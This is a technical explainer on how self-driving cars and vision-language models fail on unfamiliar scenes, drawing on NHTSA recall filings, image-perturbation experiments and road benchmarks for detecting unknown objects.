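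The hard braking suggests that the car eventually detected an obstacle or some other reason to stop, but Zoox does not say what it was. The company writes that its update improves an existing ability to detect smoke, so the system's design already accounted for smoke to some extent. After the car braked, a remote worker guided it as it reversed out. The firefighters then put cones across two of the three lanes, which gave later drivers and robotaxis a much more familiar sign of the closure.

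Waymo cars had a longer series of collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars and refers to 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes them to how its software detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection. Poor detection is plausible for a chain across a driveway, which is thin and leaves most of the space around it empty. A gate is much larger, so the gate collisions may have involved a different failure, but the filing does not separate them from the chain collisions.

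Cars can also stop detecting a person they detected a moment earlier. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that at speeds below 0.5 metres per second, its software might stop detecting a person lying in certain places right next to the vehicle.

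Zoox argued that the danger did not arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and notifies remote staff. Such a system is a good safeguard because it does not need to track the person, unlike the software that chose the Cruise car's next move.

Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerned a similar loss. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at a junction, then was involved in a collision after something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there and that the order to stop still applied. To do the same, the car's software must keep track of both the officer and the instruction.

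NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance software in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, it raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that comes before any request for a recall and does not mean the agency has found a defect. The agency was concerned that the software might not detect when glare or dust had degraded the camera image, or might warn the driver too late. The driver has to take over when the software fails, so a late warning could be as little use as the one in Tempe.

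### What the remedies change

In most of these filings, the company promises a software update. That can mean retraining a network on examples of the scene it handled badly, changing the planner's rules or adding a separate check, but the companies rarely specify which. Retraining makes that scene less novel, but it may do little for the next unfamiliar one. Engineers also have to make sure that the new behaviour does not create hazards elsewhere, such as a car braking whenever steam rises from a manhole.

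An update can also fail in ways that testing did not reveal. In December 2025, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA has since opened a query into whether the update worked, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it. School buses are common, so this case has little to do with novelty, but it is a reason not to assume that an installed update has fixed the problem.

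The alternative is to narrow the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which an operator allows its vehicles to drive. Waymo did this on the day of the flood incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

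The large advantage of a narrower domain is that the car does not have to recognise the hazard. If an operator closes a low-lying road to its fleet whenever heavy rain is likely, its cars never have to judge the depth of the water there. The method suits predictable hazards, such as rain, which is usually forecast, and freeway closures, many of which road authorities plan in advance. It is less suited to a burst water main, which happens without warning. Each restriction also reduces the service the operator can provide, and the freeway pause removed a whole class of road from five markets.

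Maps work in much the same way. An operator can mark a ramp as closed before any car reaches it, and the June recall included operational changes to identify planned construction zones. But maps can be outdated or wrong. Crews may move the cones or start early, and a map error contributed to the Cruise car moving after its crash.

Remote assistance lets a person interpret scenes that the software cannot. The car sends images and a question to a staff member, who confirms that it may proceed or suggests another way round. Zoox's reversal out of the smoke shows how useful this can be once a car has stopped, but it is much less useful at speed. At 65 mph, a car travels nearly 500 feet in the five seconds that Cruise's remote centre took to connect after its crash.

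A more basic limit is that remote staff can help only after the car requests it or something else alerts them, and a car that has not detected anything unusual has nothing to trigger a request. Waymo said its June changes would allow more remote assistance after a car entered a freeway construction zone. That could get the car out sooner, but only once a person or system has detected that it is in one.

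### When hundreds of cars ask for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. that day.

Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. In some cases, though, a car also asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog. Cars stood in the road while they waited for answers.

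Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about two for each car in the area. A supervisor at the city's hearing described fire engines and buses stuck behind the stopped cars. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told the same hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach the company.

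A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. If each car normally sends a request once every five hours, the workers receive 160 an hour and can easily answer them. Now suppose a blackout makes each moving car send a request every half hour. Requests first arrive at 1,600 an hour, and the queue grows until about 500 cars are stopped. The 300 cars still moving then send 600 requests an hour, which the workers can keep up with, and each stopped car waits about 50 minutes.

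The staffing level in this example is more than enough for ordinary days, but it fails because all the cars meet the same difficulty at once. An operator that estimates its staffing needs from the average number of requests assumes that cars need help independently of one another. That assumption fails in a blackout, and it would also fail in a flood or a wildfire, or after a software change that made every car more cautious.

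Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for an individual car, since it is reasonable to ask for confirmation at a dark junction. But when to ask was a design decision, and a design that works for one car can fail for 829. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That would be difficult if the remote system handled each car separately.

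Letting the cars send fewer requests would have shortened the queue, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the four-way-stop rule mostly worked. But it would also have removed a human check in the conditions for which Waymo had kept one. Adding staff would preserve that check, but they would have little to do on most days. An operator could also send fewer cars into the area once the first requests arrived, treating them as a warning that the whole fleet had met something unusual.

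### Are these scenes rare?

The blackout was exceptional, but in a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" It described a pattern of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. NHTSA called this inability a "functional insufficiency" and asked the companies to make the problem a priority and to present their solutions at meetings that month.

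The agency makes a strong case that a city driver should be able to handle fire engines and police roadblocks. A fleet that drives all day in a large city will meet them regularly, even if any one car seldom does, so rarity is a weaker excuse. But novelty depends on the training data, and fires can be common in a city yet scarce in a company's recordings. The letter doesn't show whether these scenes were novel to the networks involved.

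Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. According to Potter, the company reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In reply to California's ban, a spokesperson said that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". In a statement quoted by Wilkins, the company describes its November recalls as "standard steps" in its approach to safety.

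These figures and NHTSA's complaint can both be correct. Suppose a robotaxi has one-twentieth of a human driver's serious crashes per mile on ordinary roads, but ten times as many in emergency scenes and work zones. Suppose also that those scenes make up one mile in every 10,000 and that a human driver's risk is the same everywhere. The robotaxi's overall crash rate, as a multiple of the human rate, is then:

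0.9999 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 10 ≈ 0.051

That is still a reduction of about 95%. The invented numbers show that an excellent average can hide very poor performance in rare scenes, and that such performance may add little to the total number of crashes. The second point supports the argument that Waymo's cars make the roads safer overall.

However, the average is a weak answer to NHTSA's letter. Crash figures leave out a robotaxi that delays an ambulance, even though the delay may contribute to a death. They also leave out a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting the workers. For those harms, the useful figure would be the share of emergency scenes and closures that the cars handled properly.

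### What the filings leave out

Nobody outside the companies can calculate that share from the recall filings, because the filings almost never include how many times the cars encountered each kind of scene. Eleven entries into closed lanes would be a failure rate of 1.1% if the fleet had met 1,000 closures, and about 0.001% if it had met a million. Waymo did publish the number of dark signals its cars crossed during the blackout, but dividing the 1,600 stoppages by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because a car could stop more than once at the same junction or stop somewhere else.

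The companies have better data. Zoox searched its records for events similar to the one in the smoke and reported finding no others. It did not say how many smoky scenes its cars had driven through, so readers cannot tell whether one failure is a high rate. Waymo was slow to share even simple counts after the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulator's conference in January, a Waymo representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The figure of nearly 1,600 stoppages came out at the city's hearing in March.

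Recalls leave out successes because a car that stops correctly at a flooded road gives its owner nothing to report. A collection of recalls will therefore make any system look worse than a random sample of its driving would. It may also miss failures that cause no damage, such as a car driving through a shallow flood without detecting it.

The filings also lack internal data. The 2026 filings on floods, freeway work zones and smoke leave blank the space on NHTSA's form for the cause of the defect. None of the filings includes a log like the one from Tempe, let alone the numbers inside a network. The flood filing does show that the car detected the water. For the chains and the Bay Area cones, Waymo's wording does not make clear whether the software lacked the information or had it and used it badly.

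Real incidents also differ from ordinary driving in many ways at once. The Zoox robotaxi encountered thick smoke, an active fire scene and a road without cones, and no filing can show which of them caused its error. Finding out would require testing the same system on many versions of the scene, changing one thing at a time.

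## What image experiments show about familiar things in unfamiliar arrangements

Researchers can use images to separate causes that occur together in real incidents. They take a picture that a network handles correctly, change one thing, such as the angle of an object or the number of legs on a dog, and run the network again. If the output becomes wrong, the change caused the error.

Most of these experiments put familiar things into unfamiliar arrangements. Two Waymo cars encountered such an arrangement on the road when they hit the pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards.

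Image experiments are precise, and they are good evidence about what a system registers and reports, but they are only indirect evidence about how a vehicle would move. A still picture contains no motion and no later frame that might correct a mistake. Wrong answers have no consequences in the experiments, and some would have none on the road either, since a car should brake for a dog whether it counts four legs or five. The networks also produce labels or sentences rather than steering commands.

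### Odd poses and pasted objects

The early experiments tested closed-set image classifiers and object detectors. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) changed the three-dimensional pose of known objects to make a classifier fail. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the search for damaging poses used the network's own weights. The object stayed the same, so the pose must have caused the errors. But a deliberate search finds the worst cases, and most of these, unlike an overturned lorry, would rarely occur in traffic.

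*The Elephant in the Room* (2018) tested standard object detectors on familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings. The researchers cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it into another at various positions and ran the detectors on the result. When they pasted an elephant into a living room, a detector missed it in many positions. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book it had previously found, and relabel a chair as a couch.

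The effect on other objects is more worrying in driving. A detector usually computes each label from a wide area of the image, so an armchair in the lane could, in principle, make it miss a nearby cyclist. The pictures show that such misses can happen, but not how often. A pasted object also has unnatural edges and lighting, which may account for part of the effect.

### Answers that follow memory instead of the picture

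A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in free text, so it can describe things outside a fixed list of classes. It might therefore handle odd arrangements better than a model limited to such a list. Waymo uses a vision-language model for unusual scenes, and vision-language-action models (VLAs) are built from vision-language models.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this with altered versions of well-known things. They asked five leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. On the test pictures, their average accuracy was 17%:

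| Subject | Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2% |
| Game boards | one row or column added or removed | 2% |
| Car and shoe logos | a stripe, circle or similar element changed | 6% |
| Flags | one star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
| Grids of dots or tally marks | one cell breaks the pattern | 22% |
| Chess starting positions | one piece removed or replaced | 26% |
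| Optical illusions | about half altered so that the right answer reverses | 51% |

The illusions were yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score 50%. Without them, the average falls to 11%.

About 76% of the models' answers matched the familiar version, such as four legs for a dog or three stripes for an Adidas logo. When Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a five-legged animal had four legs, the models were right about 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These results show that the errors lean towards the familiar answer, but they don't prove that the models had detected the extra leg. Even if a model cannot make out the legs, "four" is a good guess, because almost every dog has four.

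Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%, so the background contributes a great deal to the error. However, other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, offsetting roughly half of the drop in familiar answers, so the models also had trouble with the counting itself.

The rest of an image can also bias a model's answer. Vo and colleagues created the grids from scratch, so the models could not have memorised them. Even so, 43% of the answers about the odd cell matched the pattern around it. A comparable mistake on the road would be reading one red signal in a row of green ones as green.

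Telling the models to rely only on the image improved accuracy only slightly, and showing them examples of altered animals did not help. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some questions, but reasoning beyond that point lowered it. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36%. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%, so some pictures were hard for people too.

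*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) describes a similar failure with classic illusions, in which many models gave the same answer after the picture had changed. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes the opposite error. Researchers showed five models altered images and asked what is usually true, as if showing them a blue banana and asking what colour bananas usually are. The models scored 86% to 96% when the picture matched common knowledge, but only 18% to 56% when the two conflicted, because they reported what was in the picture.

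These results suggest that the models do not reliably use the right source, the picture or memory, to answer a question. Memory may override the picture mainly when the visual evidence is hard to read, as with a thin extra leg, although the two experiments used different models and pictures. A self-driving car needs to give the picture more weight than memory when a usually dry road is under water, and to give general knowledge more weight than the picture when the red light ahead is one of several traffic lights carried on a truck.

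### What the encoder holds and the answer leaves out

A typical open vision-language model has three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into features, a projector that converts those features into a form the language model accepts, and the language model, which writes the answer. If the answer is wrong, the encoder may not have captured the necessary information, or a later part may have lost it or failed to use it.

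*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities by giving the encoder and the full model the same tasks. In one task, two photographs show the same scene in different light or from different viewpoints. A dot marks a point in the first photograph, and the model must choose which of four lettered dots in the second marks the same point.

To get an answer from the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues compared its features at the first dot with its features at each of the four others and chose the most similar. This required no further training. The full model answered a multiple-choice question about the same photographs, then answered it again with a blank image. The results for the encoder DINOv2 were:

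| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two photographs | 82% | 17% | 25% |
| Match the same part on two similar objects | 54% | 23% | 30% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41% | 16% | 15% |
| Say which object is closer | 89% | 65% | 60% |
| Match a painting's style | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| Find the different object | 60% | 32% | 31% |

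The encoder weights were identical in each comparison, so the full model had access to the same features. On several tasks, it did no better with the photographs than without them.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. It mostly survived the projector and the layers of the language model, with some losses in the last layer. Adding up to ten trained vectors to the prompt helped only a little. On most tasks, retraining the language model helped more than retraining either of the other parts. The main bottleneck was therefore the language model, which received the information but did not use it well.

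This is a clear laboratory case of unusable information, and it suggests that letting a separate component read the encoder directly could help cars and robots. But Fu and colleagues knew what they were looking for and which points to compare, which a monitor would not know when facing an unforeseen kind of novelty.

Other experiments found the same gap:

- **Recognising objects in photographs.** In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), probes of one older model, BLIP-2, scored 98% on features from the encoder and 99% after the projector, but the model's written answers scored 38%. Corrupting the images lowered the encoder result by only three points and left the written score almost unchanged.
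- **Judging the slant of a textured surface.** In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a probe could recover the slant almost perfectly from the encoder's first layer onwards, yet the model could not report it until the researchers had trained it on the task.
- **Naming an unusual colour.** For *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), researchers compared ten models' internal representations of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a yellow and a blue banana. The difference was about as large when a model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it correctly answered "blue".

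The banana result bears most directly on the question that Vo and colleagues' leg counts left open, because the models had registered the change and still gave the familiar answer. It is only limited evidence that a monitor could detect such changes on the road, because the researchers measured them by comparing each altered picture with its ordinary version, and a car has no ordinary version of the scene in front of it.

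The encoder's features do not always contain the answer. *Response Wide Shut?* also reports that encoders were poor at capturing how objects are arranged, which is the information a model needs when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar place. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), probes of most encoders did little better than chance at judging whether a silhouette was symmetrical or how coloured parts connected. Those probes used features averaged over the whole image, so they may have missed information that depended on position. But if the encoder did not capture the arrangement, no later component can recover it from the features.

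Probes can also make a system look better informed than it is. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work showing that a successful probe may exaggerate how much a model relies on the image, unless researchers repeat the test without the image. Vo and colleagues report that a probe of vision encoders counted legs with 95% accuracy, which supports the idea that memory overrode good visual information. But an image editor had added the extra legs, so the probe might have partly learned to recognise traces of the editing. The same caution applies to probes of robot policies.

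### When another task crowds out a hazard

A model can also leave out information because it was told to do something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) adapts a well-known experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. In the AI version, a model reports a hazard when asked for everything important but omits it when asked about something narrower.

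Most of the evidence comes from text. Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received each scenario with different instructions. When asked to report all significant findings, they mentioned the life-threatening finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

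When told more strictly to report only the nodule, all four models scored zero. This is weak evidence of a fault, because the models did what they were told. Asking for a nodule work-up is a fairer test, because a doctor who requested one would still want to hear about a collapsed lung.

For the image test, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the same models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected, the four models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases. Shin also made the same request with images that had no pasted object. GPT-4o reported an object in 36% of these, so some of its correct reports may have been guesses, but it still distinguished the two sets of images better than chance.

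Newer models differed widely in how often they omitted the dangerous finding. On 24 of the text scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases despite the narrower instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% and GPT-5 in none, although Shin excluded many of GPT-5's responses because they were empty. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, so reasoning alone was not enough to prevent the omission.

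Shin also asked a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare the original description with a narrow report by GPT-4o mini and flag any critical omission. Claude caught the missing finding in all 24 scenarios and raised three false alerts in 24 others that contained no second danger. This result is promising for monitors, but Claude read a written description that already named the hazard, so the test does not show that a second model would find a hazard in a camera image.

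The study also used only 12 base images, including two accidental duplicates and two that were not radiographs, though excluding these did not change the direction of the results. Language models judged the responses. Shin extends the argument to self-driving cars, but the 36 driving scenarios were also written descriptions, and omissions were less frequent in them.

A planner also receives no instruction like "report only the nodule." The closest parallel is a system trained to follow a lane smoothly, since that training does little to make it respond to a person standing beside the road. Shin's result makes it plausible that such a system detects more than it acts on, but only a test of a driving system could confirm this.

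### How reliable the strongest models are

Many of the models above are now old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent ones on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. They ran each question six times and estimated from the results how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

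The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, they averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92%. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, so the strongest models no longer score below people on a single try at this kind of test. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores do not give an error rate for ordinary pictures.

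Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This is partly expected because 58% of the questions included an image, but the best models also scored lower on vision than on mathematics. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and ignored the changed detail, so current models still make some errors from memory.

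More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Increasing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high raised its strict score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 points on vision. Reasoning also takes time, and there may not be enough of it when a car is approaching an obstacle.

Asking the same model again would not reliably expose its mistakes either. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try and right at least once in four tries 97.9% of the time. It failed the same few questions nearly every time, whereas if its errors had been random, four tries would almost always have included a correct answer. A monitor that flags disagreement between repeated answers would miss most of these errors because the answers agree. Such a monitor would work better for weaker models, whose answers varied more between tries.

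A second model is a better check, but it may share the first one's weakness. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. The critic in Shin's experiment worked well on text that named the danger, but it could easily make the same mistake as the first model on a picture that most models misread.

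## How detectors of unknown objects work and score on road benchmarks

A novelty detector computes a score from a network's internal values or outputs, rather than relying on a second model, so it can flag an object that no part of the system can identify. On roads, most detectors score every pixel of the camera image, because the car has to locate the unfamiliar object. Others score boxes around objects or individual lidar points.

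*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) lists 25 entries on a single benchmark for detecting unknown objects. The detectors differ mainly in whether they use the network's final scores, its internal representation, or the features of a second network trained on far more images.

### Scores computed from the logits

The simplest detector takes the highest softmax probability and treats a low value as a sign of novelty:

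s = 1 − max(p₁, …, p_N)

It works with any classifier and needs no access to the training data. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, explain that it fails when known classes are similar, because the classifier splits the probability between them, which makes a familiar object look uncertain.

The energy score uses the raw logits instead:

E = −T · log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_N/T))

T is a constant called the temperature, set to 1 in the examples below. The logarithm of the summed exponentials, or log-sum-exp, is high if at least one class has a high logit. High energy therefore means that no class fits well. Three pixels with invented logits show the difference:

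| Pixel | Logits for car, lorry, cyclist | Top softmax probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar car | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 4.07 |
| Unknown object | 0.4, −2.6, −3.6 | 0.936 | 0.47 |
| Familiar van that resembles a car and a lorry | 4, 4, 0 | 0.495 | 4.70 |

The logits of the first two pixels differ by 3.6 in every class, so their softmax probabilities are identical, but their log-sum-exp values also differ by 3.6. Softmax also ranks the van as the most novel of the three. Some detectors use the largest logit instead, which would separate the unknown object from the other two as well as log-sum-exp does here.

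Both remedies depend on the network giving unfamiliar objects low logits, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. If an armchair gets the same logits as the car, 4, 1 and 0, no formula applied to the logits can tell them apart.

### Distances and densities in the internal representation

A detector can look further back in the network, at features that the last layer may have discarded. For the Mahalanobis distance, engineers run the training images through the network and record two things for each class c: the average feature vector μ_c, and a matrix Σ_c that describes how much the features vary, separately and together. The distance of a new feature vector f from the class is then:

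d_c = √[(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f − μ_c)]

The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class. Suppose one feature of cars has a standard deviation of 2 and another, unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 0.5. An object that differs from the average car by 2 on the first feature is at distance 1, which is unremarkable, but the same difference on the second feature puts it at distance 4.

This method treats each class as a single cloud of points, although cars seen from the front and from the side may form two separate clouds. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this assumption by measuring the distance to the closest stored training example, or to the closest of a smaller set of typical examples called prototypes.

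Density methods estimate how probable the features are. Many use a normalizing flow, a reversible network that converts feature vectors f into vectors u with a simple bell-shaped distribution:

log p(f) = log p(u) + log |det(∂u/∂f)|

The last term corrects for how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around f. A low p(f) signals novelty. Shoeb and colleagues note that rare but familiar inputs also get low values, and that density models in image classification have sometimes assigned higher probability to pictures from another dataset than to pictures from their own training data.

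### Redrawn scenes, artificial outliers and rejected regions

Reconstruction detectors use one network to label every pixel and a second to generate an image from those labels, then compare that image with the original. If the first network labels an armchair as road, the second generates tarmac there, and the detector flags the mismatch. The method is slow because several networks must run in turn, and it raises false alarms where the second network reproduces complex textures poorly.

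Another approach, outlier exposure, gives the network practice. Engineers cut animals, furniture and similar things out of ordinary photographs, paste them into street scenes and train the network to be unsure about them. A typical training objective is:

L = L_known − λ · (log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N

L_known is the usual classification error on the ordinary pixels. The other term applies to the pasted pixels and is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

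Shoeb and colleagues ask whether objects are still out-of-distribution once the network has trained on them. Training on images with pasted-in dogs makes real dogs less novel to the network, so a test with dogs would no longer measure its response to unknown objects. The network might also learn to recognise the edges of the cut-outs. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues instead used an image generator to paint unusual objects into the scene, and a second model to check each one, in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026). They rejected about 11% of the attempts because of errors such as the generator redrawing the original car when prompted for a penguin.

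A further family relies on networks that first propose regions of the image and then label each region. For every pixel and class, such a network adds up how strongly each region covers the pixel, multiplied by the region's probability for that class. The total is q_k. The method RbA, short for "rejected by all", computes:

s = −(tanh q₁ + … + tanh q_N)

The tanh function keeps any one class from contributing more than 1. A car pixel with a q of 0.93 for "car" and zero for everything else scores −0.73. An armchair pixel with a q of 0.1 for each of two classes scores −0.20, and the higher score marks it as more novel. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows RbA marking only part of a damaged tyre and also flagging vegetation and distant buildings.

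### Help from pretrained models

Recent detectors often add a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a very wide range of data. The method PixOOD uses the image encoder DINOv2, and de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe its steps:

1. The encoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns each patch of 14 by 14 pixels into features.
2. A small trained network gives the patch a score for each of 19 known classes.
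3. For each class, the detector finds the nearest of 1,000 prototypes and records the distance.
4. It compares how likely that pair of numbers, score and distance, would be for a familiar patch and for an unfamiliar one.
5. It converts the resulting ratio into F_c, the share of the class's training patches that had a ratio no higher. The novelty score is 1 − max F_c.

If a patch of the armchair fits its best class only as well as the worst 1% of that class's training patches, it scores 0.99. PixOOD uses no artificial outliers. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prototypes with normalizing flows and uses features from the newer DINOv3. It then averages the scores within outlines drawn by SAM 3, a model that separates an image into objects, so that each object gets one score.

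Other detectors compare objects with text. In *ALOOD*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) train a small layer that matches an object's lidar features to the text features of a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian." An object that matches none of the sentences for known classes gets a high novelty score. Image models can also search a scene for objects that match phrases such as "road hazard", but whoever writes the phrases has to anticipate what might appear.

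*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) describes a detector that needs no training. It uses SAM 2, an earlier version of the outlining model, to outline the road, and treats places inside the outline where SAM 2 has little confidence as possible obstacles. A second model estimates depth from the same image. The detector discards any possible obstacle that is at the same depth as the road around it, such as a manhole cover.

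These methods let a car use information from a general encoder. A driving network may have no category for an armchair, but the encoder was probably trained on images of thousands of them, and a small added component can use its features to distinguish the armchair from familiar objects. However, the car then has to run a second network, and detecting the armchair this way does not show that the driving network itself represented it.

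### How researchers build the road benchmarks

Most of the camera benchmarks assume a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes with 19 labelled classes. Objects outside those classes count as unknown. They are rare and dangerous to film in traffic, so researchers usually have to place, paste or render them:

| Benchmark | Where the unknown objects come from | Test set | Area scored |
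|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016) | placed on real streets | 1,068 images | road |
| Fishyscapes Static | cut-outs pasted into Cityscapes images | 1,000 images | road and surroundings |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | selected and relabelled from Lost and Found | 275 images | road and surroundings |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track (2021) | photographs from the web | 100 images | whole scene |
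| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track (2021) | placed on roads, some at night or in snow | 327 images | road |
| OoDIS (2024) | combines Fishyscapes Lost & Found with both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks | 787 images | separate objects |
| STU (lidar) | found in traffic or placed on purpose | 51 sequences | lidar points and objects |
| WayPOP (2026) | 3D models rendered into Waymo footage | 19,665 images | objects followed across five cameras |

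Each source of unknown objects for these benchmarks has a weakness. Pasted objects resemble those used for training in outlier exposure, so a good score may reflect familiarity with pasted objects. Web photographs often show a scene from a height or angle that no car camera would have. Objects placed in a real scene look real but vary little. Shoeb and colleagues report that the cleaned version of Lost and Found contains 1,709 objects from only seven categories. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *OoDIS* that the original version also labeled children and bicycles as anomalies.

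Nekrasov and colleagues outlined each object separately because a single patch labelled "unknown" can cover a whole flock of sheep without separating the animals. For WayPOP, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) placed about 670 different 3D models at fixed points in real street scenes and rendered them as the cameras would have seen them while driving past. This gives far more variety, but the objects never move, and their lighting and the way other things block them from view are imperfect.

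### From softmax to the best recent detectors

The table below lists methods roughly from oldest to newest, with their results on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and on the cleaned Lost and Found. Average precision (AP) and FPR95 are calculated over pixels. F1 is calculated over objects, and both misses and false detections lower it. The figures for Mahalanobis distance and the road-and-depth method come from Varghese and colleagues, and the rest come from Shoeb and colleagues.

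| Method | Obstacle track: AP / FPR95 / F1 | Lost and Found: AP / FPR95 / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 16% / 17% / 6% | 30% / 33% / 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21% / 13% / 5% | 55% / 13% / 22% |
| Redrawn image | 38% / 5% / 8% | 57% / 9% / 19% |
| Entropy with artificial outliers | 85% / 0.8% / 49% | 78% / 10% / 50% |
| RbA with artificial outliers | 95% / 0.1% / 57% | 79% / 23% / 59% |
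| PixOOD | 89% / 0.3% / 51% | 85% / 4% / 44% |
| Likelihood ratio on SAM features | 92% / 0.2% / 78% | 84% / 100% / 73% |
| Road confidence and depth | 51% / 4% / 43% | 72% / 3% / 50% |

Detection scores have improved greatly, but partly because newer methods usually also have a better underlying network. Shoeb and colleagues removed this difference by testing simple scores on the same DINOv2-based network. On Lost and Found, entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, reached an average precision of 37% without outlier training and 85% after training with artificial outliers. The largest logit reached 60% without outlier training. Training with outliers also lowered accuracy on the known classes by about two percentage points, which matters because known objects are far more common on the road.

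One method has an average precision of 84% and an FPR95 of 100% on the same images. It can score only the regions that SAM outlines, so it probably gave some obstacles no score. If those obstacles make up more than 5% of all obstacle pixels, the method can detect 95% of obstacle pixels only by flagging every pixel in the images. Average precision alone would not show that a detector like this could detect most obstacles very well but miss the rest entirely.

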